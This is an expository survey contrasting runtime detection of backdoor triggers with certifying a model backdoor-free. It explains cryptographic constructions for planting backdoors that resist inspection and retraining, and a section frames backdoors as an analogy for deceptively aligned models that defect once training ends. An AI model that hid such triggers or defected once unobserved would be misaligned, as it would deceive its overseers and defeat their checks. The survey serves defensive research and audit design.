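# Detecting a backdoor trigger at runtime versus certifying that a model has no backdoor

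## Two questions about a model that may hide a behaviour

A backdoor is a change to a machine-learning model that makes it behave differently on certain rare inputs and normally on almost all others. An input on which the changed model behaves differently from the original is called a trigger. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a secret password typed into a language model. Someone who receives a model from a supplier they do not fully trust can ask whether the current input is a trigger, or whether the model has any triggers at all. Researchers have proved quite different results about these two questions, and the difference matters when deciding how to divide effort between searching a model before release and monitoring it in use.

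### A bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns "approve" or "reject". The bank tests it on past applications it held back and finds the accuracy it paid for. But the company has built in a backdoor that approves any application with a certain pattern in its least significant digits. It can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service. A customer who would otherwise be rejected asks for, say, $20,013.57 instead of $20,000, and the classifier approves the loan.

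Triggers can take other forms. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a supplier. The supplier might hide a list of favoured people in the detector so that their filings always pass, which makes those filings the triggers. Or the supplier might make every fraudulent filing pass after a tiny edit, such as changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St.", with a secret key needed to work out which edit. Every filing is then a small edit away from a trigger, but almost no filing from an honest person is one.

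The company in these stories is the attacker and the bank or tax office is the defender. Write f for the original model, f\* for the backdoored one, and D for the distribution of ordinary inputs, meaning loan applications as they arrive when nobody is cheating. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, put two conditions on a backdoor with trigger x\*:

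P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The disagreement rate ε is the largest fraction of ordinary inputs on which the two models may differ. A small ε makes the backdoor hard to notice in everyday use.

This definition compares f\* with f, not with the truth. An honestly trained fraud detector with 90% accuracy misclassifies one application in ten but has no backdoor. The definition also requires f, which the defender usually does not have. If the bank did have f, it could run both models on each incoming application and compare the answers to determine whether that application was a trigger. It still would not know whether any other application would be a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, for one of their constructions, a defender who can query both models cannot feasibly find any input on which the models differ.

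A defender's ability to find a backdoor depends heavily on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they have the model's full description, which for a neural network means its architecture and all its weights. The simplest backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues build can be added to any network and is visible only with white-box access. It splits the input's coordinates into n groups and checks whether the number of non-negative coordinates in each group is odd or even. If all n results match the bits of a secret string, the network's own answer is ignored and the output is the sign of one designated coordinate. For any given input, a randomly chosen secret string matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is under one in a trillion at n = 40. An attacker who knows the string can make any input match by flipping at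 most n signs, and can choose the answer with one more flip. A white-box defender can see the added components, while a black-box defender sees an ordinary classifier. Other constructions in the same paper stay hidden even from a white-box defender.

### The two questions and their variants

Let f′ be the model in the defender's hands, which may be f or f\*. In runtime detection the defender also holds one particular input x′ and must decide whether

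f′(x′) ≠ f(x′).

In model-level detection there is no suspect input, and the defender must decide whether

f′(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one x.

Some researchers call these dynamic and static detection. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano makes the same distinction between recognising an attack as it arrives and finding backdoors in models "at rest". He expects the former to be "radically easier" because the defender at runtime already has the trigger and only needs to recognise it.

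A proof that f′ has no triggers would answer the runtime question for every input in advance, but a perfect runtime detector would answer the model-level question only if the defender ran it on every possible input. Learning only that a model is backdoored is also of limited help to a bank that wants to keep using its classifier, because the bank still wouldn't know which applications to worry about.

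Each question covers several tasks of different difficulty.

| Question | Goal | What the defender has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Tell backdoored models from clean ones | A verdict on f′ that beats guessing |
| Model-level | Find a trigger | Some x with f′(x) ≠ f(x) |
| Model-level | Certify | A proof that no such x exists |
| Runtime | Flag the input | A verdict on x′ |
| Runtime | Predict the clean output | The value f(x′) |
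| Runtime | Give a safe output | An answer for x′ that a backdoor cannot steer |

Certification is the most demanding of the model-level goals. A fast procedure that certified a fair share of clean models and never certified a backdoored one could also be used to tell the two apart, so wherever telling them apart is infeasible, this kind of certification is infeasible too. The reverse does not hold, because a test that classifies models correctly 99% of the time is useful but doesn't prove that a particular model is clean. A model audit, meaning a practical search for hidden behaviour, doesn't prove this either. An audit that finds nothing is still evidence that the model is clean, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Contests have set the easier tasks. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, which ARC cites, entrants receive a model and must either say whether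 it has a backdoor or construct an input that triggers the backdoor.

At runtime, flagging and predicting are equivalent when the model's output is a single yes or no. If the bank knows that the original classifier would not have output "approve", it also knows that the classifier would have output "reject". Christiano and colleagues treat the two tasks as equivalent for this reason. The tasks differ when outputs are richer, because knowing that the original model would have written a different paragraph is not enough to work out what that paragraph would have been.

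The requirement for a safe output is weaker in one respect, because the output need not match f(x′). Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues want an output that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. This kind of mitigation involves no detection, and they compare it to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

### Why testing cannot certify

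The bank's first instinct will be to test harder. Suppose an application consists of 40 yes/no fields. There are then 2⁴⁰ possible applications, about 1.1 trillion, and suppose exactly one of them is a trigger. If the bank tries a billion applications at random, the probability that it hits the trigger is about

10⁹ / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or 0.09%. For an even chance it would need roughly 760 billion tests. And 40 bits is very little, eight characters or fewer in most encodings of text. At 60 bits the same billion tests succeed with a probability of less than one in a billion.

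Clean tests put an upper bound on how common triggers are. If a fraction ε of ordinary inputs are triggers, then N independent tests all miss with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is close to e^(−εN) when ε is small. That probability falls to 5% when εN reaches ln 20, or about 3, so a tester who has run about 3/ε clean tests can say with 95% confidence that the trigger rate is below ε. A billion clean tests put the rate below three in a billion at the same confidence. Lowering the bound to 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about 3.3 trillion random tests, three times the number of possible applications. Testing every application once would take fewer tests and is the only way to reach certainty by testing, but it is impossible for inputs the length of a real document.

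The calculation overstates the assurance that testing gives, for two reasons. It assumes that the bank recognises a trigger when it hits one, but without the original model a wrong approval looks like any other approval. More seriously, the bound applies only to D, the distribution of honest applications. The attacker and the attacker's customers choose their own inputs, so even if the trigger rate among honest applications is three in a billion, every application from people who have paid for profile cleaning may be a trigger.

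Rare behaviour escapes testing even when nobody chooses inputs maliciously, because a released model handles far more requests than a tester can send. At a rate of one in a billion, ten billion requests produce ten failures on average. *PosteriorBench* (2026) gives this as the reason for seeking better ways to sample rare outputs, since drawing enough ordinary transcripts becomes impractical as the behaviour gets rarer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They use that trend to forecast risks at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. The method cannot forecast a backdoor that leaves every output unchanged except on its trigger, because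 test queries without the trigger show no trend to extrapolate.

### What "indistinguishable" means

Proofs show that, for certain models, a defender who can't find a backdoor by querying the model can't find it by inspecting the weights either. These proofs rely on computational indistinguishability, a notion from cryptography that can be explained as a game. A referee tosses a coin and trains a model honestly on heads or with a backdoor on tails. The defender receives the model and guesses which it was. Blind guessing is right half the time. The honest and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable if no test that runs in a feasible amount of time does more than very slightly better than that.

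Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues state it for two families of distributions, Pₙ and Qₙ, where n is a security parameter that the attacker can raise, much as one lengthens a cryptographic key. For every randomised test A that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n),

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Pₙ] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Qₙ]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every positive k as n grows. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if this bound holds when A receives the full description of the model, and black-box undetectable if it holds when A can only send queries. Statistical indistinguishability is stronger because it allows A unlimited computation.

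Two indistinguishable distributions can produce models with visibly different weights, but nobody can feasibly work out which model came from the attacker. If the distributions are only computationally indistinguishable, a defender with unlimited time might still succeed, for instance by trying every possible key. The results also assume that particular mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, are hard.

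### After a flag

A runtime detector is useful only if the defender can act on what it detects. The bank can refuse the application, pass it to a human loan officer or a different model, or investigate how the pattern got there. Christiano and colleagues argue that runtime detection is sufficient when the attacker can modify the model only once, because it resembles letting the defender modify the model afterwards. The classifier and its detector together form a new system, which the attacker has no chance to alter.

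If the bank receives a million honest applications and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, loan officers must review ten thousand false alarms and may not find a single real trigger. ARC suggests shutting a flagged system down and retraining it on the flagged input, but concedes that this may be inadequate where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or where nobody can judge what the right output would have been. The stakes can be lower when the flagged items are training examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) proposes that developers investigate these examples or simply discard them.

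### Deceptive alignment

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, study backdoors mainly as a stand-in for deceptive alignment. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A deceptively aligned model performs well in training to serve some goal of its own, then defects once it believes that defecting will no longer get it modified. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* maps this onto the terms above. D is the training distribution, f is a model that cooperates everywhere, f\* is the deceptively aligned model, and x\* is a "defection trigger", an input with clues that training is over. The runtime question becomes whether a model is defecting on its current input. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect.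 Their positive results come from a game with a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptively aligned model would defect on inputs selected by its own reasoning.

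## Proofs that inspection cannot rule out a backdoor

The proofs about what an inspector can find concern backdoors that an attacker plants deliberately, keeping the secret that activates them. This case is simpler than deceptive alignment, which nobody plants on purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) described two main ways to hide such a backdoor. The attacker can use a digital signature, which conceals the backdoor from anyone who can only query the model. Hiding it in the random numbers that training starts from conceals it even from someone who reads every weight.

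The attacker has two algorithms. *Backdoor* replaces the honest training procedure, *Train*, and outputs a model together with a secret key. *Activate* takes any input x and the key, and outputs a nearby input x′ that the model classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if models from *Backdoor* are computationally indistinguishable from models from *Train*. The defender may know both algorithms and lacks only the key.

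### A signature as the trigger

A digital signature scheme gives its owner a secret signing key and a public verification key. The owner can use the signing key to compute a signature σ for any message m. Anyone with the verification key can check that σ is valid for m, but they can't feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

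To backdoor the loan classifier, the attacker treats each application as a pair (m, z), where z might be a set of digits too small to matter. The altered classifier runs both the original classifier and the signature check. It returns the original answer unless z is a valid signature of m, in which case it returns the attacker's answer. A customer of the profile-cleaning service sends in m, gets back a signature σ, and replaces z with σ. An honest applicant could trigger the backdoor only by submitting a valid signature by accident.

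An attacker can add this backdoor to any existing classifier without the training data. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Reading the altered classifier's code doesn't help a defender find a trigger, because the code contains only the verification key. Collecting other customers' cleaned applications doesn't help either, because each signature fits only its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

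An inspector with white-box access can still see the signature checker, because the 2022 construction does not hide it. Some lattice-based signature checks need only four layers, though, so adding one to a deeper network does not increase its depth. An inspector who recognises the checker can reject the model without finding a trigger. They can also run the checker on each application as it arrives and catch every trigger, which suggests that detecting triggers at runtime can be much easier than certifying that a model has no backdoor.

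Further training by the bank can leave the backdoor fully intact. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent changes nothing. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. An alert customer would be suspicious of a network that training doesn't change, but would not learn from this what was hidden in it.

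### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

The white-box construction uses a method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The trainer draws vectors g₁, …, g_m from a standard Gaussian distribution and phases b₁, …, b_m at random, and never changes them. Training fits only the output weights w₁, …, w_m of the classifier

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

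where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. This is a network with one hidden layer.

The attacker picks a secret vector k with few non-zero entries and draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, under which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is almost always close to a half-integer such as −1/2, 1/2 or 3/2. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn:

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + k⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

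Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and "reject" becomes "approve" whatever the output weights are. The attacker tampers only with the random number generator, so the backdoor works even if the client chooses the data and the method for fitting the weights and checks that the attacker followed both exactly.

The vectors gᵢ fall into thin parallel bands perpendicular to k, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows k can see the bands by projecting the vectors onto it. A defender who doesn't know k must distinguish the vectors from ordinary Gaussian samples, a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). An efficient solution to CLWE would yield an efficient algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary high-dimensional lattices. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and much of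 the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on that assumption.

Under this assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored network from a normally trained one, even if the tester has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The trigger needs to change only about d^c of the input's d coordinates, for any constant c > 0, which is about ten coordinates when d = 10,000 and c = 1/4. They also sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, common units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

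The attacker in this construction never trains a clean model f, so the proof compares two distributions of models, and x + k counts as a trigger because the network gives the reverse of its own answer on x. A defender needs to see only one application before and after cleaning to subtract one version from the other and get the key k, which can then activate the backdoor on any input.

### How much the Fourier-features key is worth

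Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples (small input changes that cause a wrong answer) than the key provides. They credit this problem to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The 2022 paper had presented key-based changes as smaller, at size d^c, than naturally occurring adversarial examples, at roughly √d.

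The undetectability proof still holds, but the profile-cleaning service has little to sell if any competent outsider can do the same job better. Honestly trained networks of this type must share the weakness, because an efficient attack that worked only on backdoored networks could be used to detect them. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) warned that an undetectable backdoor could make a perfectly robust classifier indistinguishable from one in which every input has an adversarial example. That reasoning is valid for training methods that produce robust classifiers, but training with random Fourier features apparently does not produce them.

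*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds a working version of the construction with two standard Python libraries, numpy and scipy. With 64 input dimensions, 1,200 features and a key that changes ten coordinates, the backdoored classifier reached 68.8% accuracy, against 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the real key reversed 86.9% of its answers, while adding a random fake key reversed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance. The real key fell short of 100% because the code used the loosest permitted setting for how close ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ must come to a half-integer. A tighter setting raised the figure to between 99.8% and 99.9%.

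Collins and colleagues then ran three statistical tests on the weights and three on the models' behaviour, and none found a significant difference between backdoored and clean models. This held as the share of coordinates that the key touches varied from about 8% to 50%. These results are weak evidence of undetectability. The behavioural tests may lack power, because they also found no difference between two separately trained clean models that were not identical. None of the tests searched for the hidden direction, as a serious inspector would. Nobody knows whether CLWE is hard at these sizes either, since the reductions concern growing dimension and the largest network in the experiments had 128 input dimensions. The paper shows that planting such a backdoor takes no special cryptographic software, but Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the hardness assumption remains untested.

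### From indistinguishable to uncertifiable

The step from "no test can tell them apart" to "no test can certify" takes only a few lines. Let T be any procedure that reads a model and either accepts it as clean or rejects it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose this distance is δ for honest and backdoored models. "T accepts the model" is one such event, so

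|Pr[T accepts an honest model] − Pr[T accepts a backdoored model]| ≤ δ.

If test T accepts honest models with probability p, it must accept backdoored ones with probability at least p − δ. With p = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, that minimum is 0.94. If 1% of models on the market have this backdoor, passing the test lowers the probability that the bank's model has it from 1% to about 0.95%.

A stricter test accepts fewer honest models as well as fewer backdoored ones. If the bank requires T to reject 99% of backdoored models, T must also reject at least 94% of honest ones. A certificate must never go to a backdoored model, so it could go to at most 5% of honest ones.

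The same inequality holds for the Fourier-features backdoor with a far smaller right-hand side, n^(−ω(1)), but only for tests that run in polynomial time. For backdoors that are close in total variation distance, it holds for every test, regardless of running time.

Combining many tests on one model doesn't get around the bound, because the combination is itself a test, but testing many models can. Suppose a supplier sells the bank twenty models, either all honest or all backdoored with independent keys. The limit on the bank's advantage then rises from 0.05 to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. So at a distance of 5%, the bank might detect a pattern across a supplier's models, but at a cryptographically small distance it would have practically no chance of doing so.

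The inequality applies to a particular way of planting backdoors. Poisoning the training data may leave traces that a spectral analysis of the network's internal activity can detect, so a model that passes this analysis is less likely to contain that kind of backdoor. An audit's value therefore depends on how likely the attacker was to use a method it can detect.

### Deep networks whose honest versions hold the same secret

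The 2022 white-box constructions stop at one hidden layer and protect the attacker only against defenders with limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues remove both restrictions for networks that satisfy three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by an m × n matrix of Gaussian random numbers, with m much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
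- The remaining layers, taken together, are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

These conditions are restrictive but plausible. Engineers use random compression because it cuts the number of parameters while roughly preserving distances between data points, and some researchers try to make networks more robust by limiting how much they can stretch distances.

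The backdoor in this work gives the attacker collisions rather than flipped labels. A collision is a pair of different inputs that the model maps to almost the same output. Collisions matter for models that turn images into lists of numbers so that other software can compare them. An attacker who can change an image substantially while barely changing its output could get a false match, or keep a system from noticing a real change.

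To plant the backdoor, the attacker draws a vector z whose n entries are each +1 or −1. They then draw each row a of the first-layer matrix A from the usual Gaussian distribution, subject to the condition that |⟨a, z⟩| is at most κ√n, where κ is about 2^(−n/m). The product Az is then tiny, so

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

for every input x. The later layers can't stretch this small gap by much, so x and x + z come out almost the same. The rest of training goes ahead as usual.

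The distribution of A differs slightly from that of an ordinary Gaussian matrix. The attacker's procedure is more likely to produce matrices that nearly cancel many ±1 vectors, because more choices of z lead to them. Compared with honest sampling, the probability of each matrix is multiplied by a factor proportional to N(A), the number of ±1 vectors that A nearly cancels. Most of the proof is therefore devoted to showing that N(A) barely varies from one random matrix to the next.

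The theorem has two parts. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, all weights included, is at most about √(m/n). The strength of the backdoor is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Both bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Strength compares two gaps between outputs: the smallest gap that an efficient attacker without z can find, divided by the largest gap that the holder of z ever gets. Above 1, the key is worth having. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance comes to about 0.1 and the strength to about 10²⁷ divided by β. Getting the distance down to 0.05 would take an input about 400 times as long as the first layer's output.

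Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the distance bound is nearly tight, by giving a simple test that achieves it. The inspector adds up the squares of all the entries in the first layer. Planting z removes almost all the variation along one direction in each row, which lowers the expected total by about m. In the example, the expected total of about a million drops by 100, but the total naturally varies by about 1,400, so the test is only slightly better than guessing. No other test, however slow, can do much better.

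Honest models contain the same collisions, so a certificate stating "this model has no colliding inputs" would be false for them too. There are 2ⁿ candidates for z, and a typical Gaussian matrix nearly cancels some of them by chance. The honest trainer doesn't know which ones, and finding one appears to be infeasible. The best known polynomial-time algorithm gets κ down to about √(m/n), or 0.1 in the example, while the attacker starts with a z for which κ is 2^(−100). Honest and backdoored models differ in whether somebody knows z, and the weights contain almost no information about that. A trainer can also use z harmlessly, by revealing it to prove that they made the model. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on two inputs.

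The paper's experiments lie outside the range where the theorem is informative. Its demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, uses a trained network whose first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A linear classifier on top of the network reached about 89% accuracy, so the architectural conditions still permit useful learning. But at that size √(m/n) is 0.57 and the strength formula gives less than 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a backdoor would be hidden or that it would be useful.

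In another experiment, with n = 100 and a single layer, the planted vector gave output gaps of around 10⁻¹⁰, hundreds of millions of times smaller than the 0.03 to 0.13 reached by the best of three search algorithms. Getting gaps this small required setting κ near 10⁻⁹, far below 2^(−n/m). Honest matrices almost never contain such a vector at that setting, so a defender with unlimited time could tell them from matrices with a planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they have not proved it.

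### Backdoors in pre-trained classifiers

Most people who download a model get one that somebody has already trained, with no layer of frozen random numbers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, try to extend the 2022 approach to such models. Their attack leaves the main body of an image classifier alone and alters the fully connected layers at the end. For selected columns w of a layer's weight matrix, the attacker substitutes

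w + η + ξs,

where η is a vector of Gaussian noise, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random number drawn separately for each column. The attacker also computes a faint pattern that, when added to any image, pushes the network's internal activity along s. The altered columns carry this signal from layer to layer until it raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

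Pre-trained weights don't come from any known distribution, so the proof uses the original model plus the noise alone, w + η, as its clean reference. To distinguish the backdoored model from this reference, a defender must decide whether a set of Gaussian vectors has extra variance along an unknown sparse direction. This problem is called sparse PCA, and its hardness follows from a widely believed conjecture about finding small groups of fully connected nodes in random graphs. The guarantee is weaker than in the lattice-based constructions. A defender's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but nobody has proved how fast, and known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out a cryptographically small bound.

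Choudhary and colleagues' argument that any sound detector must pass the noisy model depends on the noisy model computing the same function as the original on every input, but their lemma covers only inputs that the original classifies by a clear margin. In their measurements, the two models agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of samples, depending on the network and dataset. More importantly, a practical defender may not mind wrongly rejecting models with added noise. If honest suppliers don't add noise, a detector can reject every noisy model without turning any of those suppliers away for it, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a detector.

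The experiments covered three architectures and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's class in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases. On a traffic-sign dataset, the average success rate was between 60.8% and 75.0%, with large variation between runs. Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with a mean advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

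Measuring accuracy is a simpler test and might have done better. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a ResNet-18 scored 94.3% both when clean and with only the noise, but 85.2% on average with the backdoor. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could catch many of these backdoored models. The theorem concerns very wide layers, and the drop in accuracy suggests that it doesn't describe networks of the size tested. The vision transformer is more worrying, because on CIFAR-10 it lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy while the trigger worked 99.6% of the time.

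### Which models and attackers the proofs cover

None of these proofs covers an ordinarily trained language model facing a white-box inspector. The signature backdoor can be added to any model, but a white-box inspector can see it. The Fourier-features backdoor requires a model with a single hidden layer of fixed random features. The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues does not cover even a standard image classifier, because reducing the data to ten class scores breaks the bi-Lipschitz condition. Ordinary ReLUs also break it, since they map all negative numbers to zero. A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues does apply to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it depends on a form of program scrambling that takes a great deal of computation, and that even the backdoor-free models in the comparison must contain scrambled circuits.

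This limits how far the proofs apply to today's systems, but it doesn't give a defender a working test. To certify a large transformer, a defender would have to explain why a backdoor can't be hidden there in the same way, and since 2022 the proofs have moved towards more realistic architectures. It is fair to conclude that no method can certify every architecture from the weights alone. Whether one could work for a particular architecture in common use remains open.

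These papers also assume an unusually powerful attacker, who knows the cryptography and can choose the random numbers or edit the finished weights. No such attacker is involved when a model becomes deceptive through ordinary training, and nobody has shown that gradient descent would produce a backdoor with the structure these proofs require. The proofs therefore apply only indirectly to deceptive alignment.

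*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoor detection as a statistical test and proves a "no-free-lunch" theorem, which states that universal detection is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values. A universal detector must work against every attacker without knowing anything about how the attacker operates. The theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but, as Pichler and colleagues stress, it does not rule out detecting a known type of attack. The cryptographic results are stronger in this respect, because they hold even when the defender knows the attacker's whole method except for the key.

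### What can still be certified

The inequality between acceptance rates applies to tests of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a defender who can also supervise training have the supplier prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because corrupting those is enough to plant the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The client could supply the random numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one is honest.

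Applied to the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, this would leave all the collisions in place but ensure that nobody had planted one. The client gets assurance about how the model was trained. However, proving that a computation was done correctly takes much more work than running it. The approach also suits only a client who knows how to train the model but lacks the hardware. A bank that hires a supplier for its expertise has no agreed training procedure to check against, and someone who downloads a finished model has no training run to supervise.

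The other option is to exclude only a stated family of triggers. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) try to prove that a network has no trigger that works at or above a chosen success rate. They combine random sampling with abstract interpretation, which takes a whole set of possible inputs at once and computes a region that must contain all their outputs. If that region excludes the attacker's target, no input in the set can produce it.

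A verifier can combine sampling with proof. Suppose a family of patterns, such as small patches in the corner of an image, includes one that would work as a trigger on 90% of images. That pattern would work on every image in a random batch of ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Now suppose the verifier takes seven such batches and proves for each that no pattern in the family works on the whole batch. If the 90% trigger existed, all seven proofs would succeed less than 5% of the time. Each proof covers every pattern in the family, including ones nobody thought to try, which ordinary testing cannot do.

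But the result doesn't cover patterns outside the family or triggers with a lower success rate. A fraud detector that passes the filings of a few favoured people would easily satisfy it. So would a model with the signature backdoor, which has no fixed pattern because each message needs a different signature.

Exact verification is also hard in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method works in all cases unless P = NP. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which ReLUs do which, the network becomes linear and easy to check, but 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers can often rule out most of these in bulk, so they can still succeed on particular networks. Approximate methods such as abstract interpretation run faster, but the regions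 they compute can be too loose to prove some true statements.

The Fourier-features backdoor shows that even a simple family of triggers can be too broad for useful certification. Its trigger is a single fixed vector k that changes only a few coordinates, so a defender could rule it out by proving that no sparse vector reverses the network's answers on most inputs. If lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, however, any efficient and sound verifier for this property must fail to certify almost all honest networks of this type, since otherwise it could distinguish them from backdoored ones.

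## Proofs that a trigger can be detected when it arrives

A defender who can't rule out triggers in advance may still recognise one when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, and prove that the defender can win if the backdoor is rare enough and the attacker can't choose the trigger. How rare it has to be depends on how many examples it takes to learn the kind of function the model computes.

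### The moves of the game

Both players know a class F of functions that take n bits as input and output 0 or 1. For example, F might contain every function that a certain network architecture can compute. The defender commits to a detection procedure, which the attacker knows. The game then goes as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from F.
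2. A referee draws the trigger x\* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input x from D. On tails, the defender receives f\* and x\*.

The defender should accept on heads and reject on tails. The attacker's choice counts only if f\* is ε-valid, meaning it meets both conditions in the definition of a backdoor: it disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, and it disagrees with f on x\*.

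If f\* breaks either condition, the defender wins on tails whatever it answers. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection procedure wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The defender has the function's full description, whereas the 2024 model of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues allows only black-box queries. The defender can also draw ordinary inputs from D and run the function on them. The bank, for example, has a large file of past applications but doesn't know which of them the original classifier would have approved.

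Because x and x\* both come from D, a detector that looks only for strange inputs can do no better than guessing. The restriction to outputs of 0 and 1 matters less than it might seem because, as ARC points out, one can read a richer output one bit at a time.

### Why having the input helps

Consider a digital lock that opens for exactly one n-bit password z. It computes a function that equals 1 at z and 0 everywhere else, and F contains all 2ⁿ such functions. Let D be uniform, so an ordinary input is a random guess at the password, and let the attacker choose z at random.

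The referee now draws x\*. The original lock almost certainly rejects x\*, so the backdoored lock must accept it. The only function in F that accepts x\* is the lock whose password is x\*. This lock and the original differ on only two inputs, z and x\*, so the backdoor is valid for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ.

Suppose the defender has to judge the lock without an input. Both the original lock and the backdoored one have uniformly random passwords, so they are identically distributed and the defender can only guess at random. This argument needs no cryptography, and it holds even if the defender has unlimited computing power. The defender can read the password in the lock's description but has nothing to compare it with.

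A defender can't detect the backdoor from the lock f′ or the input x′ alone, but with both can check whether f′(x′) = 1. The backdoored lock always opens for its trigger. An honest lock opens for a random input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is the false alarm rate. The test misses the trigger if x\* happens to equal z, which is just as unlikely.

This false-alarm rate is an average over D. The password's rightful owner would set off the alarm every time, but the test works because, by assumption, the owner makes only one in 2ⁿ attempts. If the owner made more than a fraction ε of the attempts, no attacker could change the password without violating the first validity condition.

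### Why the trigger has to be random

Christiano and colleagues reverse this example to show what happens when the attacker sees x\* before choosing f. The attacker uses the lock that x\* opens as the original, and a lock with a new random password as the backdoored version. x\* opens the original but not the backdoored version, so it is a valid trigger.

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the defender now receives a lock with a random password and an unrelated random input. No detector can therefore win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker has removed a rare behaviour instead of adding one, and it is normal for a lock to reject a random input.

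An attacker who could choose the trigger could pick x\* at random and then choose both functions to suit it. The rules therefore require the attacker to commit to the original function f before x\* is drawn at random, and to choose the backdoored function f\* afterwards. Without a rule like this, nothing in the game would distinguish f from f\*, and the attacker could swap them.

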